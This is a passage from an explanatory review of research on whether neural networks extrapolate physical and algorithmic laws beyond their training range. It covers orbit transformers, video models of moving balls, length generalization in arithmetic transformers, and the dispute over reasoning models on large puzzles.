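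Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to predict forces around a star of one solar mass and tested them on a star of two. They scored how well the predicted force's direction matched the true one, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a right angle on average. The plain network scored 0.27, and the one with relative positions and the time task scored 0.41. The heavier star has about 200 times the mass of any in the original training, but Christou and colleagues acknowledge that gravity points toward the star whatever its mass. A network could therefore score well without responding to the mass. In a check on one orbit with another network, a fixed direction scored 0.388, while the network's predictions scored 0.373.

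Force was also hard to read from these networks without fine-tuning. Linear probes for acceleration on four of the frozen networks had errors about 99% as large as those from always guessing zero. Internò and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.91 for their orbit transformer, but the networks differed in their training data and in other ways, so that high score does not hold for orbit transformers in general.

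Christou and colleagues also intervened on the system by adding a second planet that exerts no pull, which leaves the first planet's true path unchanged. For the network with relative positions, the error on the first planet rose from 0.66 to 5.04 AU², about the same as assuming that the planet stays still. For the network with the distance component, it rose from 0.62 to 12,795 AU² in one arrangement. A network that used Newton's law and had been given the fact that the new planet exerts no pull would have predicted the same path as before. But these networks received no masses and had trained only on systems with one planet, so the failure may come partly from the unfamiliar input. Running the network separately on each star-planet pair solved the problem, because this built in the fact that the planets do not affect each other.

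### Building Newton's laws of motion into the network

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022), an earlier project, gave its network much more help. It used 30 years of real positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The network calculates an interaction between each pair of bodies, adds up the interactions on each body and divides the total by a number it learns for that body. This is Newton's second law, with the learned number as the mass. The design also makes the interactions within each pair equal and opposite, as his third law requires. The researchers supplied distances as logarithms and randomly rotated the training data so that the network would not favor any direction.

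The network had to learn only how the interaction depends on the masses and the distance. PySR then fitted formulas to the learned interaction, and the best one had the form of Newton's law of gravity. The researchers replaced the network's interaction with this formula and estimated the masses again, and the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also forecast the orbits better than the network, whose predictions began to drift after several months.

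The result does not contradict the failures of ordinary transformers. Lemos and colleagues say that the discovery was possible only because of the laws and symmetries they supplied. Their design set the model up to find a force law, much as taking logarithms prepared the exoplanet data for a power law. The data still determined which force law it found, and could have favoured another dependence on distance.

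Lemos and colleagues expect the formula to hold at any scale, even for galaxies, but the network to be accurate only on inputs like its training data. For the halved star, the formula halves the pull on every planet because the Sun's mass is a separate factor, so a planet on a circular orbit escapes along the parabola. The network also has a number for the Sun's mass, but that number stayed at 1 throughout training, and the next heaviest body, Jupiter, has about a thousandth of that mass, so the data don't determine what interaction the network would compute for a Sun of mass 0.5.

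## Video models trained on moving and colliding balls

Unlike the orbit transformers, which received each planet's position as numbers, a video model receives only pixels, so it must also work out where the objects are and how fast they move. When OpenAI introduced its video model Sora in 2024, it called scaling up such models a promising path to general simulators of the physical world. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this idea with a simulation simple enough that they could set the training range exactly.

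### Speeds and sizes outside the training range

Each video has 32 frames covering 3.2 seconds and shows one or two coloured balls in a flat world ten units wide. In the first task, a ball moves sideways at constant speed. In the second, two balls collide and bounce apart without losing energy. In the third, a ball launched sideways falls under gravity. The training videos used radii from 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds from 1 to 4 units per second. The out-of-range tests used radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0, speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6.0, or both. The fastest test ball's speed is about four standard deviations above the training average. It is 1.5 times the fastest training speed, a much smaller extrapolation than the fortyfold one to wide exoplanet orbits.

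The models were *diffusion models*, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Kang and colleagues trained models with 22 million to 310 million weights from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos. Each model receives the first three frames and generates the rest. Three frames are enough to show the ball's speed, so in the constant-speed task a model only has to move the ball the same distance in each frame.

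To score a video, a program finds a ball's centre by averaging the positions of all the pixels of that ball's colour. It calculates the ball's velocity from the change in the centre from one frame to the next, and the score is the average difference between this and the true velocity in the simulator. The program skips frames in which part of a ball is out of view. Even the simulator's own videos have an error of 0.010, because pixels show a ball's position only approximately, so a model can't be expected to do better than that.

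In the constant-speed task, the 310-million-weight model trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012 in range and 0.427 out of range. The in-range error is almost entirely measurement error. The out-of-range error is about 36 times as large, and if it were in a constant direction, it would put the ball about 1.2 units out of place by the end of the video. Measurement error does not explain the increase, since the simulator's own out-of-range videos also had an error of 0.010.

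More data and larger models reduced the in-range error but did not reliably reduce the out-of-range error. For a model with 90 million weights, the out-of-range error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million weights did no better. In the collision task, supplying the starting state as numbers raised the out-of-range error slightly, and supplying it as text raised it greatly.

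The models were much better at filling gaps in the training range than at extrapolating beyond it. For collisions, Kang and colleagues removed square blocks of starting-speed combinations for the two balls from the training data. The models predicted well for the missing combinations when training data surrounded the block, but badly for speeds outside the convex hull of the training data. The hull is a useful boundary because the researchers defined it by two physical variables rather than thousands of pixels. A wide enough gap caused errors even in the constant-speed task. After training only on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, a model given a ball of intermediate speed tended to predict that it would speed up or slow down towards one of those two ranges.

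### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues also tested scenes in which every object was familiar but the combination was new. They used PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and collide. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations, or *templates*. The researchers kept ten templates for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, using 100,000 videos per template. Ten people then judged whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

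| Training templates | Implausible videos, familiar templates | Implausible videos, new templates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

A smaller model trained on all 60 templates produced implausible videos for 24% of the new templates, so model size mattered here too.

Recombination is a different task from extrapolation to new values. Even the six-template set included every pairing of the eight kinds of object, so a model could learn from examples how a jar and a bar interact. A new template requires it to combine several such interactions in one scene. For a ball with a speed of 6, the model must instead extend the relationship between speed and movement to speeds it has no examples of, and how it does so depends on its inductive bias.

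However, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. PHYRE scenes contain too many similar shapes for the program to measure velocities reliably, so people judged the videos by first impression. A ball moving at 90% of its correct speed would probably look fine to them but would add to the velocity error in the first experiment. The number of training videos also rose from 600,000 to 6 million along with the number of templates. More videos alone probably don't explain the improvement, because the models had almost no room to improve on familiar templates.

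### Copying the nearest training case

Kang and colleagues trained a model only on videos of balls moving from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0. Given a ball slower than any in training, the model generated one that moved too fast. They then trained a second model on the same videos plus their mirror images, so that half the balls moved from right to left. This model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction just after the frames it had been given, although nothing in the scene could have turned the ball around. The researchers conclude that the models imitate similar training videos instead of applying a general rule.

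"Similar" must mean more than similar in velocity. A ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so a model that matched velocities would never reverse its direction. Kang and colleagues therefore tested which features matter most by training models on videos in which two features always appeared together, then separating those features in the test.

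| Training videos | First frames of the test | What the model generated |
|---|---|---|
| Red balls and blue squares | A blue ball | A blue square |
| Small red balls and large blue balls | A large red ball | A smaller red ball |
| Slow red balls and fast blue balls | A slow blue ball | A much faster blue ball |

In the test of colour against shape, the model kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 cases. Across all pairings, the order of priority was colour, size, velocity and then shape, although size ranked only slightly above velocity. When every ball was red, speeds and sizes stayed accurate, so the errors came from the conflict between features.

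Kang and colleagues suggest that the order reflects how many pixels each change affects. Repainting a ball alters almost every pixel in it, while turning it into a square alters only the corners. They checked this by replacing the square with a ring, which differs from a ball in many more pixels. The model then no longer always preserved colour, and sometimes turned a red ring into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring.

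The model can also fail on new combinations of familiar features. It had seen slow balls and blue balls in training, but it failed on a slow blue ball because colour had predicted speed perfectly. This test works like an intervention on colour. Repainting a ball doesn't change its path, so a model that had captured the mechanism would predict the same motion for either colour. The result is easier to interpret than the error of 0.427 because the test needs no extrapolation in speed or size.

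### Models with physical assumptions built in

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same simulator in *Learning How the World Evolves* and again tested outside the training range. Their model turns each frame into a short list of coordinates. It calculates a velocity and an acceleration from the first three frames, and a small network predicts only how the acceleration changes. Fixed arithmetic then updates the acceleration, velocity and position in turn. In the constant-speed task, the model's position error was 0.044 in range and 0.046 out of range, while a standard diffusion model's error was 0.081 in range and 0.705 out of range. When the researchers removed the fixed arithmetic from their model, its out-of-range error rose to 0.297.

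The model's success is mostly evidence for the assumption in its design, as with the logarithms for exoplanets. At constant speed the acceleration is zero, so the network only has to output roughly zero and the arithmetic carries the ball forward at any speed. The coordinates also separate motion from appearance. After training only on red balls moving right, the model correctly predicted the path of a blue square moving left. *Render, Don't Decode* (2026), which represents video differently, also reports success on radii and speeds outside the training range and illustrates it with four sequences.

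*Semigroup-JEPA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a much farther extrapolation. Its model takes the strength of gravity as an input and predicts a compact summary of each future frame instead of its pixels. For falling shapes, gravity averaged 4 in training, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The test values ran from −2, where objects fall upwards, to 10, so both ends were 12 standard deviations from the training average. On squares, the model's errors in position, velocity and rotation were 31% to 48% lower than those of a rival that used a fixed, pretrained image network.

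Liu and colleagues checked that the model uses gravity by giving it a false value while leaving the videos unchanged. Larger mismatches generally led to larger errors. But a lower error than a rival's does not mean that the model has found the law. For free flight, the researchers derive a limit on the error of a single prediction step in a simplified linear version of the model. The limit grows in proportion to

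√(1 + (g − μ)²/σ²),

where g is the test gravity and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation in training. At g = 10 this is about 12, so the guarantee is 12 times weaker than at the training average. In a related task, a robot arm that used the model's representation caught a ball in 23.3% of attempts, up from 9.5% with the rival's.

### A demonstrated rule against a common one

Kang and colleagues' model changed a ball's speed even though the first frames showed that speed. Xiao, Bao and colleagues studied a similar conflict with collisions in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026). A model first watches a demonstration in which two objects collide, which reveals how bouncy they are and how their masses compare. It then sees half a second of a new scene with the same objects and must predict the next five seconds. The new scene begins before any collision,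 so only the demonstration shows which rule applies.

Some collision rules were up to 16 times as common in training as others. The researchers compared each prediction with two correct simulations, one following the demonstrated rule and one following a common rule. In their example of a rare rule, an existing method called MaNGO predicted a path that stayed closer to the common outcome after the collision. The uneven frequency of the rules makes this test difficult, but it lies inside the training range because each rule and each starting state had appeared in training, though never together.

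Xiao and colleagues designed a method with an adjustable weight, τ, that sets how much a rule's frequency in training affects whether it is chosen. The method chooses the rule with the lowest value of E − τ log n, where E measures how badly the rule explains the demonstration and n is how often it appeared in training. If one rule appeared 16 times as often as another, the rarer rule is chosen only if its E is lower by more than about 2.8τ. At τ = 0, frequency has no direct effect on the choice. In two-dimensional scenes, the method's average position error was about half that of MaNGO, the next best. Both this method and the model of Li, Liu and colleagues learn corrections to a built-in assumption about motion, which is constant velocity in this method and constant acceleration in the other model.

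### Whether the results apply to large video models

One objection to Kang and colleagues' experiment is that small models trained on one narrow simulation reveal little about large models trained on varied video. Videos showing only balls with speeds of 1 to 4 provide little evidence that constant motion is a general rule, far less than videos of cars, birds and rockets.

Kang and colleagues partly anticipated this by fine-tuning Stable Video Diffusion, a model already trained on large amounts of internet video, on the constant-speed task. Its error was 0.051 in range and 0.908 out of range, both worse than the errors of a similarly trained model that started from scratch. Pretraining therefore did not solve the problem, but the long fine-tuning may have weakened whatever the model had learned about motion. Internò and colleagues made a similar argument about force in the orbit transformers.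 Stable Video Diffusion also dates from 2023, and much stronger models have appeared since.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence for the objection in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They fine-tuned six large video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Before fine-tuning, none of the models could produce a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. The researchers then tested the fine-tuned models on videos in which the shaking was halved, switched or stopped partway through, in ways unlike any training record. The best model followed at least 60 of the 63 changes accurately, and five of the six followed at least 53.

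The same five also reproduced a subtler effect, that a pendulum released from 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer to complete a swing than one released from 10 degrees. This effect made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos, so a model could have fitted them well without learning it. Most training swings were small, which makes the large releases a partial test of extrapolation. But the shaking took each lamp through many angles and speeds, so the training videos probably covered the pendulum's possible states far better than those of Kang and colleagues covered the range of speeds.

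In the pendulum tests, four of these five models did not reproduce the effect when they received only a single image of a lamp held at an angle. One of them, Hunyuan, left the lamp hanging in mid-air. When it received two seconds of earlier motion ending in the same position, the lamp swung correctly. Hunyuan had learned how a pendulum moves but could not infer from one image that the lamp was about to fall, so a test using only single images would have wrongly suggested that it had not learned the law.

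Large models still make basic mistakes in ordinary scenes. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) found that balls in generated videos fall too slowly, and that a small added module corrects this and also works on slopes. In *Apple-π* (2026), which compares 11 models on 400 mechanics problems, the best video model scored 0.473 out of 1 overall and 0.315 for generating the full motion. The best of eight models in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) scored 57.76 out of 100. These benchmarks measure how well the models follow familiar laws, but they do not test extrapolation beyond a known training range, because they mostly use ordinary physical events and the training videos of the leading commercial models are not public.

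The objection is therefore partly right. Kang and colleagues show that more data from a narrow range does not teach this kind of model to extrapolate, but their result doesn't establish that large video models haven't learned mechanics. However, a model trained on wider data may succeed without extrapolating, and outsiders usually can't check whether it extrapolated.

Changing gravity is a promising test because almost all real video comes from Earth. In *PhysEditWorld*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026) replayed the same actions in video-game scenes under different gravity, then fine-tuned a large model on the resulting videos. They tested the model before and after fine-tuning on one new scene, at 0.25, 0.75 and 10 times normal gravity. The original model produced almost no falling motion at any setting. After fine-tuning, stronger gravity always produced faster acceleration. These exact values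 were new to the model, but all three lie within the fine-tuning range of 0.05 to 20 times normal gravity.

Getting the order right is also a weak test. Between the lowest and highest settings, gravity rose 40-fold, but the measured acceleration rose only about 3.5-fold. The 3.5-fold figure is rough because Hu and colleagues estimated the motion from the generated images, which don't determine its scale. It still suggests that the model learned to make things fall faster when the prompt specifies stronger gravity, but not that acceleration is proportional to gravity.

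## Transformers trained on short problems and tested on long ones

When a video model fails on an unfamiliar speed, researchers often can't tell whether it lacks the law of motion or failed for another reason. Arithmetic removes much of this uncertainty. Researchers know the exact rule for adding whole numbers, a computer can check every answer, and adding 500-digit numbers involves the same digits and the same kinds of steps as adding 5-digit ones. Many researchers therefore train transformers on short problems and test them for *length generalization*, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than any in training.

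### Carrying, and a shortcut that works on short sums

When we add 381 and 619, the ones column gives 1 + 9, which is 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The tens column then gives 8 + 1 + 1, again 10, and the hundreds column gives 3 + 6 + 1, also 10. The answer is 1,000. Its first digit depends on the last digits of both numbers because the carry passes through every column.

Suppose a network has learned to compute the carry into each column from only the three columns to its right, as if no carry could come from farther away. This shortcut always works for numbers with up to three digits. For 3,581 + 6,419 the correct answer is 10,000, but the shortcut gives 0, because the carry that produces the leading 1 starts four columns away.

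Random sums rarely expose this mistake, because long carry chains need many consecutive columns in which the digits add up to 9, and only one column in ten does. The shortcut gets about 99.9% of random 5-digit sums right, and still about 80% of random 500-digit sums. It could therefore pass a test on random numbers but would fail one on long carry chains.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, tested networks on sums of random numbers and on sums chosen for their long carry chains. With sums in their ordinary form, the networks did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training. After the researchers labelled the columns with letters, so that 54 + 37 became a5 b4 + a3 b7, the networks could add longer random numbers, whether they wrote the answer from the left or from the right. On 50-digit sums with the longest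 possible carry chains, only the networks that wrote the ones digit first succeeded, and most of those needed training on sums of more than 40 digits.

The order matters because a transformer writes one digit at a time and can read what it has already written. If it starts with the ones digit, it can always work out the carry from the previous column. For example, if a column with 3 and 6 produced a 0, it must have received a carry and passed one on. A network that starts from the left has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything. Zhou and colleagues still got left-to-right networks to solve the hard sums by training them on an even mix of short and long carry chains. These networks had failed earlier partly because long chains hardly ever occurred in their training data.

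Some networks don't even learn one procedure for all the lengths inside the training range. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) cites an experiment in which small transformers trained on one-digit and three-digit sums failed on two-digit sums.

### Failing because of unfamiliar positions

A transformer usually gets the order of its input from a *position encoding*, a set of numbers that marks each item's place. In the simplest kind, the network learns a separate list of numbers for each position. If training stops at position 50, the list for position 51 still holds its random starting values. A network could then have a correct procedure for addition but fail on longer sums because it can't locate the digits. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues placed short training examples at random points in a longer window, so that every position received some training.

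*Sinusoidal* encodings describe a position by the heights of several waves of fixed lengths. *Rotary* encodings, which many language models use, rotate parts of the network's internal representation by angles that grow with position. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* points out that the slowest rotations never complete a full turn within the training length, so longer inputs produce angles that are new to the network. A common fix is to compress a long input's positions into the trained range.

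Aguilar and colleagues isolated the effect of the encoding with a task in which only position matters. The correct label at position t depends on the remainder when t is divided by a period P. A fixed random mapping assigns one of 256 labels to each remainder, and the input symbols are random and carry no information. They trained a transformer and two *state-space models*, Mamba and S4D, on four periods and tested them on the next two. State-space models read a sequence in order and keep a running memory of it. The table gives out-of-range errors for a period of 256. In-range error was 0.0% in all nine cases, and guessing gives an error of 99.6%.

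| Network | Exact-period encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Learned encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.0% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Mamba | 0.0% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| S4D | 0.0% | 99.4% | 98.7% |

The exact-period encoding is the pair sin(2πt/P) and cos(2πt/P), which repeats every P positions, so it supplies the period as the pair (sin x, cos x) did for the sine wave. With the other two encodings, a network can fit the training data by memorising a label for each position. With the learned encoding, even a network that had detected the period could not apply it, because the untrained numbers for a new position don't show where in the cycle it falls. The other encodings the researchers tried had errors between about 5.5% and 99%. Some of these could have represented the right period, but training did not reliably find it.

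Unfamiliar positions don't explain every failure. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept the input length at 256 and changed only how far back a network had to look to copy a group of symbols. They trained networks on distances of 15 to 25, and accuracy fell at other distances even though every position was familiar. Networks with rotary encoding did worst, and networks with no position encoding did best. Networks without position encoding can still infer order, because each item has access only to the items before it.

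When a better encoding helps a model solve longer problems, it is also unclear what the model has learned. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a scaffold marking each digit's place helped a small language model add numbers longer than those it was trained on. The scaffold contains no rule for carrying, so the model had to learn that from examples. But the paper attributes most of the improvement to the scaffold, which limits how the model can extend those examples. It argues that lining up digits correctly is not the same as having a procedure that stays reliable at any length.

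### Which tasks should generalize

Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict the tasks on which transformers will generalize to longer inputs. It uses RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, a small programming language designed to match what a transformer can compute. RASP programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L also forbids most arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs.

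Counting from one number to another has a short program. Networks trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on counts of up to 100, but networks trained on a single length did not generalize at all. *Parity* (whether a list contains an even number of 1s) has no known short program, and networks failed on it. Writing down the running result after each 1 reduces the task to many small steps, and every network trained to do this on lists of up to 40 symbols solved lists of 50.

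The conjecture is about which tasks transformers generalize on and doesn't address what happens inside the network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports that networks that generalize on such tasks often do contain simple RASP programs.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. The learner receives the correct outputs for all inputs up to length n/2 and, among the transformers that fit them, picks one that nearly minimises a measure of complexity. For tasks in a certain class, the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length n once the training length passes some finite threshold. In this class, attention may depend on the symbols, on nearby positions or on a repeating pattern of positions, but not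 on arbitrary distant positions.

The proof works by elimination. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one first fails at some finite length. Once the training data extend past all those lengths, only algorithms that are correct at every length remain. The sine and its polynomial could agree closely on the training range and diverge beyond it because nothing limited the candidates in this way.

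Ordinary addition lies outside the class. Suppose one person holds the first half of an input and another holds the second half. For tasks in the class, the second person needs only a short message about the first half, and the message's size grows with the logarithm of the input length. For addition, the message must convey every digit of the first number, which takes about 3,300 bits for a 1,000-digit number. Letter labels change the task, because a network can then match digits by label instead of by position.

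Huang and colleagues also trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For one set of 17 tasks, they had found suitable programs for 13 and proved that none existed for the other four. The transformers generalized to the longer inputs on the 13 tasks with programs but not on the other four.

### How long the training inputs must be

That theorem guarantees a sufficient training length but doesn't say what it is. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first estimates for transformers with one or two layers. Their argument is that short inputs can stand in for long ones. Let f be the learned transformer and g the correct one. For any long input x, they construct a short input z that both transformers treat almost exactly as they treat x. If f and g agree on all short inputs, then

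f(x) ≈ f(z) ≈ g(z) ≈ g(x),

so they also agree on x.

For example, suppose the task is to report what share of a string's letters are a's. The share is the same in a string of ten letters with six a's as in one of a million letters with 600,000. A network that uses only shares will give both strings the same output, so its behaviour on the short one determines its behaviour on the long one. A network that also responds to total length could give them different outputs, which is why the proof restricts how the network may use position.

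For one layer, the sufficient length is at most proportional to the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε².

Here p is the numerical precision in bits, γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, L measures the size of the weights, and Δ is the period of the position encoding. S is the number of different symbols, τ is the distance over which exact position matters, and ε is the tolerated error. Doubling Δ can raise the second expression 128-fold. These are upper bounds, so a network may need far less.

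No general formula of this kind exists for deeper networks. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for all two-layer programs in C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting. Such a program can encode an equation in whole numbers so that it accepts some input only if the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can decide whether such equations have solutions. So no algorithm can calculate, for every such program, how long an input may need to be to distinguish it from a program that accepts nothing.

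Yang and colleagues found a length bound for transformers with fixed numerical precision, but it grows exponentially with program size. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces this to polynomial growth when length is measured on a compressed form of the string.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (October 2026) treated the length and number of training inputs together in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. In one task, a network must decide whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. The answer is no for every string shorter than 15 letters, so no number of such strings can teach the rule. Only about three in a million random 15-letter strings contain the whole alphabet, but about 60% of random 50-letter strings do. A moderate increase in length can therefore replace a very large number of examples.

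Experiments at five times the training length showed the same pattern. The bounds contain constants too large to give realistic numbers for a particular model, but they help explain an older result that Yang and colleagues cite. Models with 50 million to 3 billion weights all failed to add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits, while training on 30 digits was enough to add 60-digit numbers.

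### Networks that agree on short inputs and differ on long ones

The theorems assume an ideal learner. In practice, many networks fit the training data, and which one training produces can depend on chance. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) studied this in *looped transformers*, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly so that longer problems can get more rounds of computation. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) had reported that this design extrapolates better than ordinary transformers.

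Kuo and colleagues trained on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and tested on 20 to 60 digits, repeating each experiment from 32 random starting points. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The second column of the table gives results when the best number of loops is chosen for each sum using the correct answer, which is what the network could achieve with perfect stopping. The third column gives results for a stopping rule that doesn't need the answer.

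| Number of loops in training | Accuracy, best number of loops | Accuracy, practical rule | Standard deviation across runs, best number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| Equal to the number of digits | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| Number of digits, randomly varied by up to 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Chosen by a learned stopping rule | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

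Some runs stayed accurate on much longer sums, while others with similar in-range scores collapsed soon after 20 digits. A failure in one run is therefore weak evidence about what a type of network can learn. Randomly varying the number of loops narrowed the spread, but networks with consistent results can still be inaccurate. On a copying task, replacing one loop per symbol with the learned stopping rule cut the standard deviation from 13.2 to 2.7 points but also lowered the best-loop accuracy from 68.7% to 43.2%.

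*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) offers one explanation for such differences. It calculates the share of a small transformer's possible weight settings that solve a task exactly at length n. In the original design, this share shrinks in proportion to n⁻³, so a tenfold increase in length makes exact solutions a thousand times rarer. Changing how the network scales one internal signal slows the decline to n⁻¹. When the models were trained on lengths of up to 51, this change raised average accuracy at length 511 from 60% to about 85% over 20 runs.

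Results for addition still range from immediate collapse to near-perfect extrapolation. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) trained networks on sums of one to eight digits, then tested them on longer sums, supplying the correct earlier part of the answer at each step. At nine digits, an ordinary transformer got 59% of the answer tokens right and the best looped one got 68%. At 32 digits, every model got between about 15% and 17% right.

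*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trains small controllers that move step by step between a limited set of states. Several runs trained on sums of at most three digits were still correct at 5,000 digits, more than 1,600 times the training length. The paper also constructs false rules that fit the same training data, so the data alone did not determine the correct rule, and the restricted design and training method favoured it.

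Longer training can make extrapolation worse. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained language models on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on retrieval tasks two to four times as long. With *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, performance peaked after roughly 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, performance peaked at 44,000 steps, then fell to almost half its maximum by the end of training.

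This finding complicates the theory, since the ideal learner of Huang and colleagues relies on a penalty that includes the size of the weights. That penalty also discourages attention between distant positions, which weight decay does not do directly. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, worked much better when Vasylenko and colleagues moved it to a different point within each layer. With this change, a 3-billion-weight model trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens could find a planted fact in texts 64 times as long.

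### Evidence from inside the networks

Researchers can sometimes identify a network's procedure directly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours, an operation called modular addition. The network represents each number as an angle at several frequencies. To add a and b, it combines the angles with trigonometric identities and gives each possible answer c a score based on

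cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is the frequency. The cosine reaches 1 only when c is the right answer. At k = 1 the neighbouring answers score 0.998, so the network adds up several frequencies to separate them.

This is a real algorithm, though it is unlike the way people add, and it is exact for all 113 × 113 pairs of numbers on the clock. But the network has no input for a larger number, so finding the algorithm doesn't show that the network could generalize to longer problems.

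In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues traced short sums through several large language models and found that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics" rather than an orderly procedure. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a number within a certain range, and raise the scores of some answers. Their combined effect usually gives the correct answer the highest score. There is little reason to expect heuristics tied to particular ranges to give correct answers on much longer numbers, though a model that writes out its working can break a long sum into short ones.

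*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) connected a transformer's failure on longer inputs to an internal shortcut. The transformer received a list of coloured shapes, a second list that assigned an item to each shape, and a question such as which item belongs to the red shape. Its accuracy was 100% with up to eight shapes and 37.2% with more. The researchers then copied internal activity from one input into another, choosing the inputs so that tracking a shape by its place in the list would give a different answer from tracking it by its colour and shape. The transformer almost always gave the answer expected from tracking place in the list.

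Further training on pictures, still of at most eight shapes, made the network match by content instead and raised its accuracy on longer text lists to 69.5%. Inserting meaningless filler to familiarise the original network with later positions raised accuracy only to 57.5%. Doing both raised it to 83.6%. Unfamiliar positions therefore accounted for part of the original failure, and the shortcut accounted for much of the rest.

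### The dispute over large puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested *reasoning models*, language models that write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles but failed completely above a certain size, even when the prompt contained the algorithm. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit in the models' reasoning.

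A reply by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the test had produced false failures. Some solutions were too long for the models' output limits. Some river-crossing puzzles, with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, had no solution, yet the models lost marks for not solving them. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves, the models wrote one.

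Unsolvability fully explains the failures on the unsolvable puzzles, but the output limit explains only some of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. If a move takes about ten tokens, 15 discs need more than 300,000 tokens, well over the limit of 64,000. But ten discs need only about 10,000, and models were already failing at around that size. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests with only solvable river crossings, models handled more than 100 pairs but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs.

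Small errors could account for much of that remaining failure. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and a single mistake ruins the solution. It would then solve about 77% of puzzles with 8 discs, 36% with 10 and practically none with 15, even though it follows the same procedure throughout. The exponential curve with a slightly wrong slope likewise had the right form but failed far from the data. Compounding errors don't explain everything, because the Apple researchers also found that on the hardest puzzles, models wrote less working as the size increased, even with room to write more.

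A fairer test would ask for one move at a time from a given position and check whether the error rate rises with the number of discs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) came close to this. It gave a small language model the strategy, asked for single moves and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The system solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, so the puzzle's size did not itself prevent the system from applying the strategy.

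Much stronger models have since replaced those in the dispute, and they can write and run programs. This lets them add 500-digit numbers or solve a 15-disc tower without producing each step themselves, which solves the problem for most users. But a test that allows programs measures whether a model can state a rule in a form that works at every length, not how reliably the network would carry out the same steps on its own.

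## Language-model agents looking for the laws of invented worlds

A language model that writes programs can also run experiments, propose a law, write it as code and check it. But its training data includes physics textbooks, so if it returns Newton's law of gravity after seeing a few orbits, it may only be recalling the formula, as a small model seemed to do with the Feynman formulas. Extrapolation can't distinguish recall from discovery, because the law is equally accurate far from the data either way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore treats rediscovering a known law as evidence of competence but not of scientific creativity.

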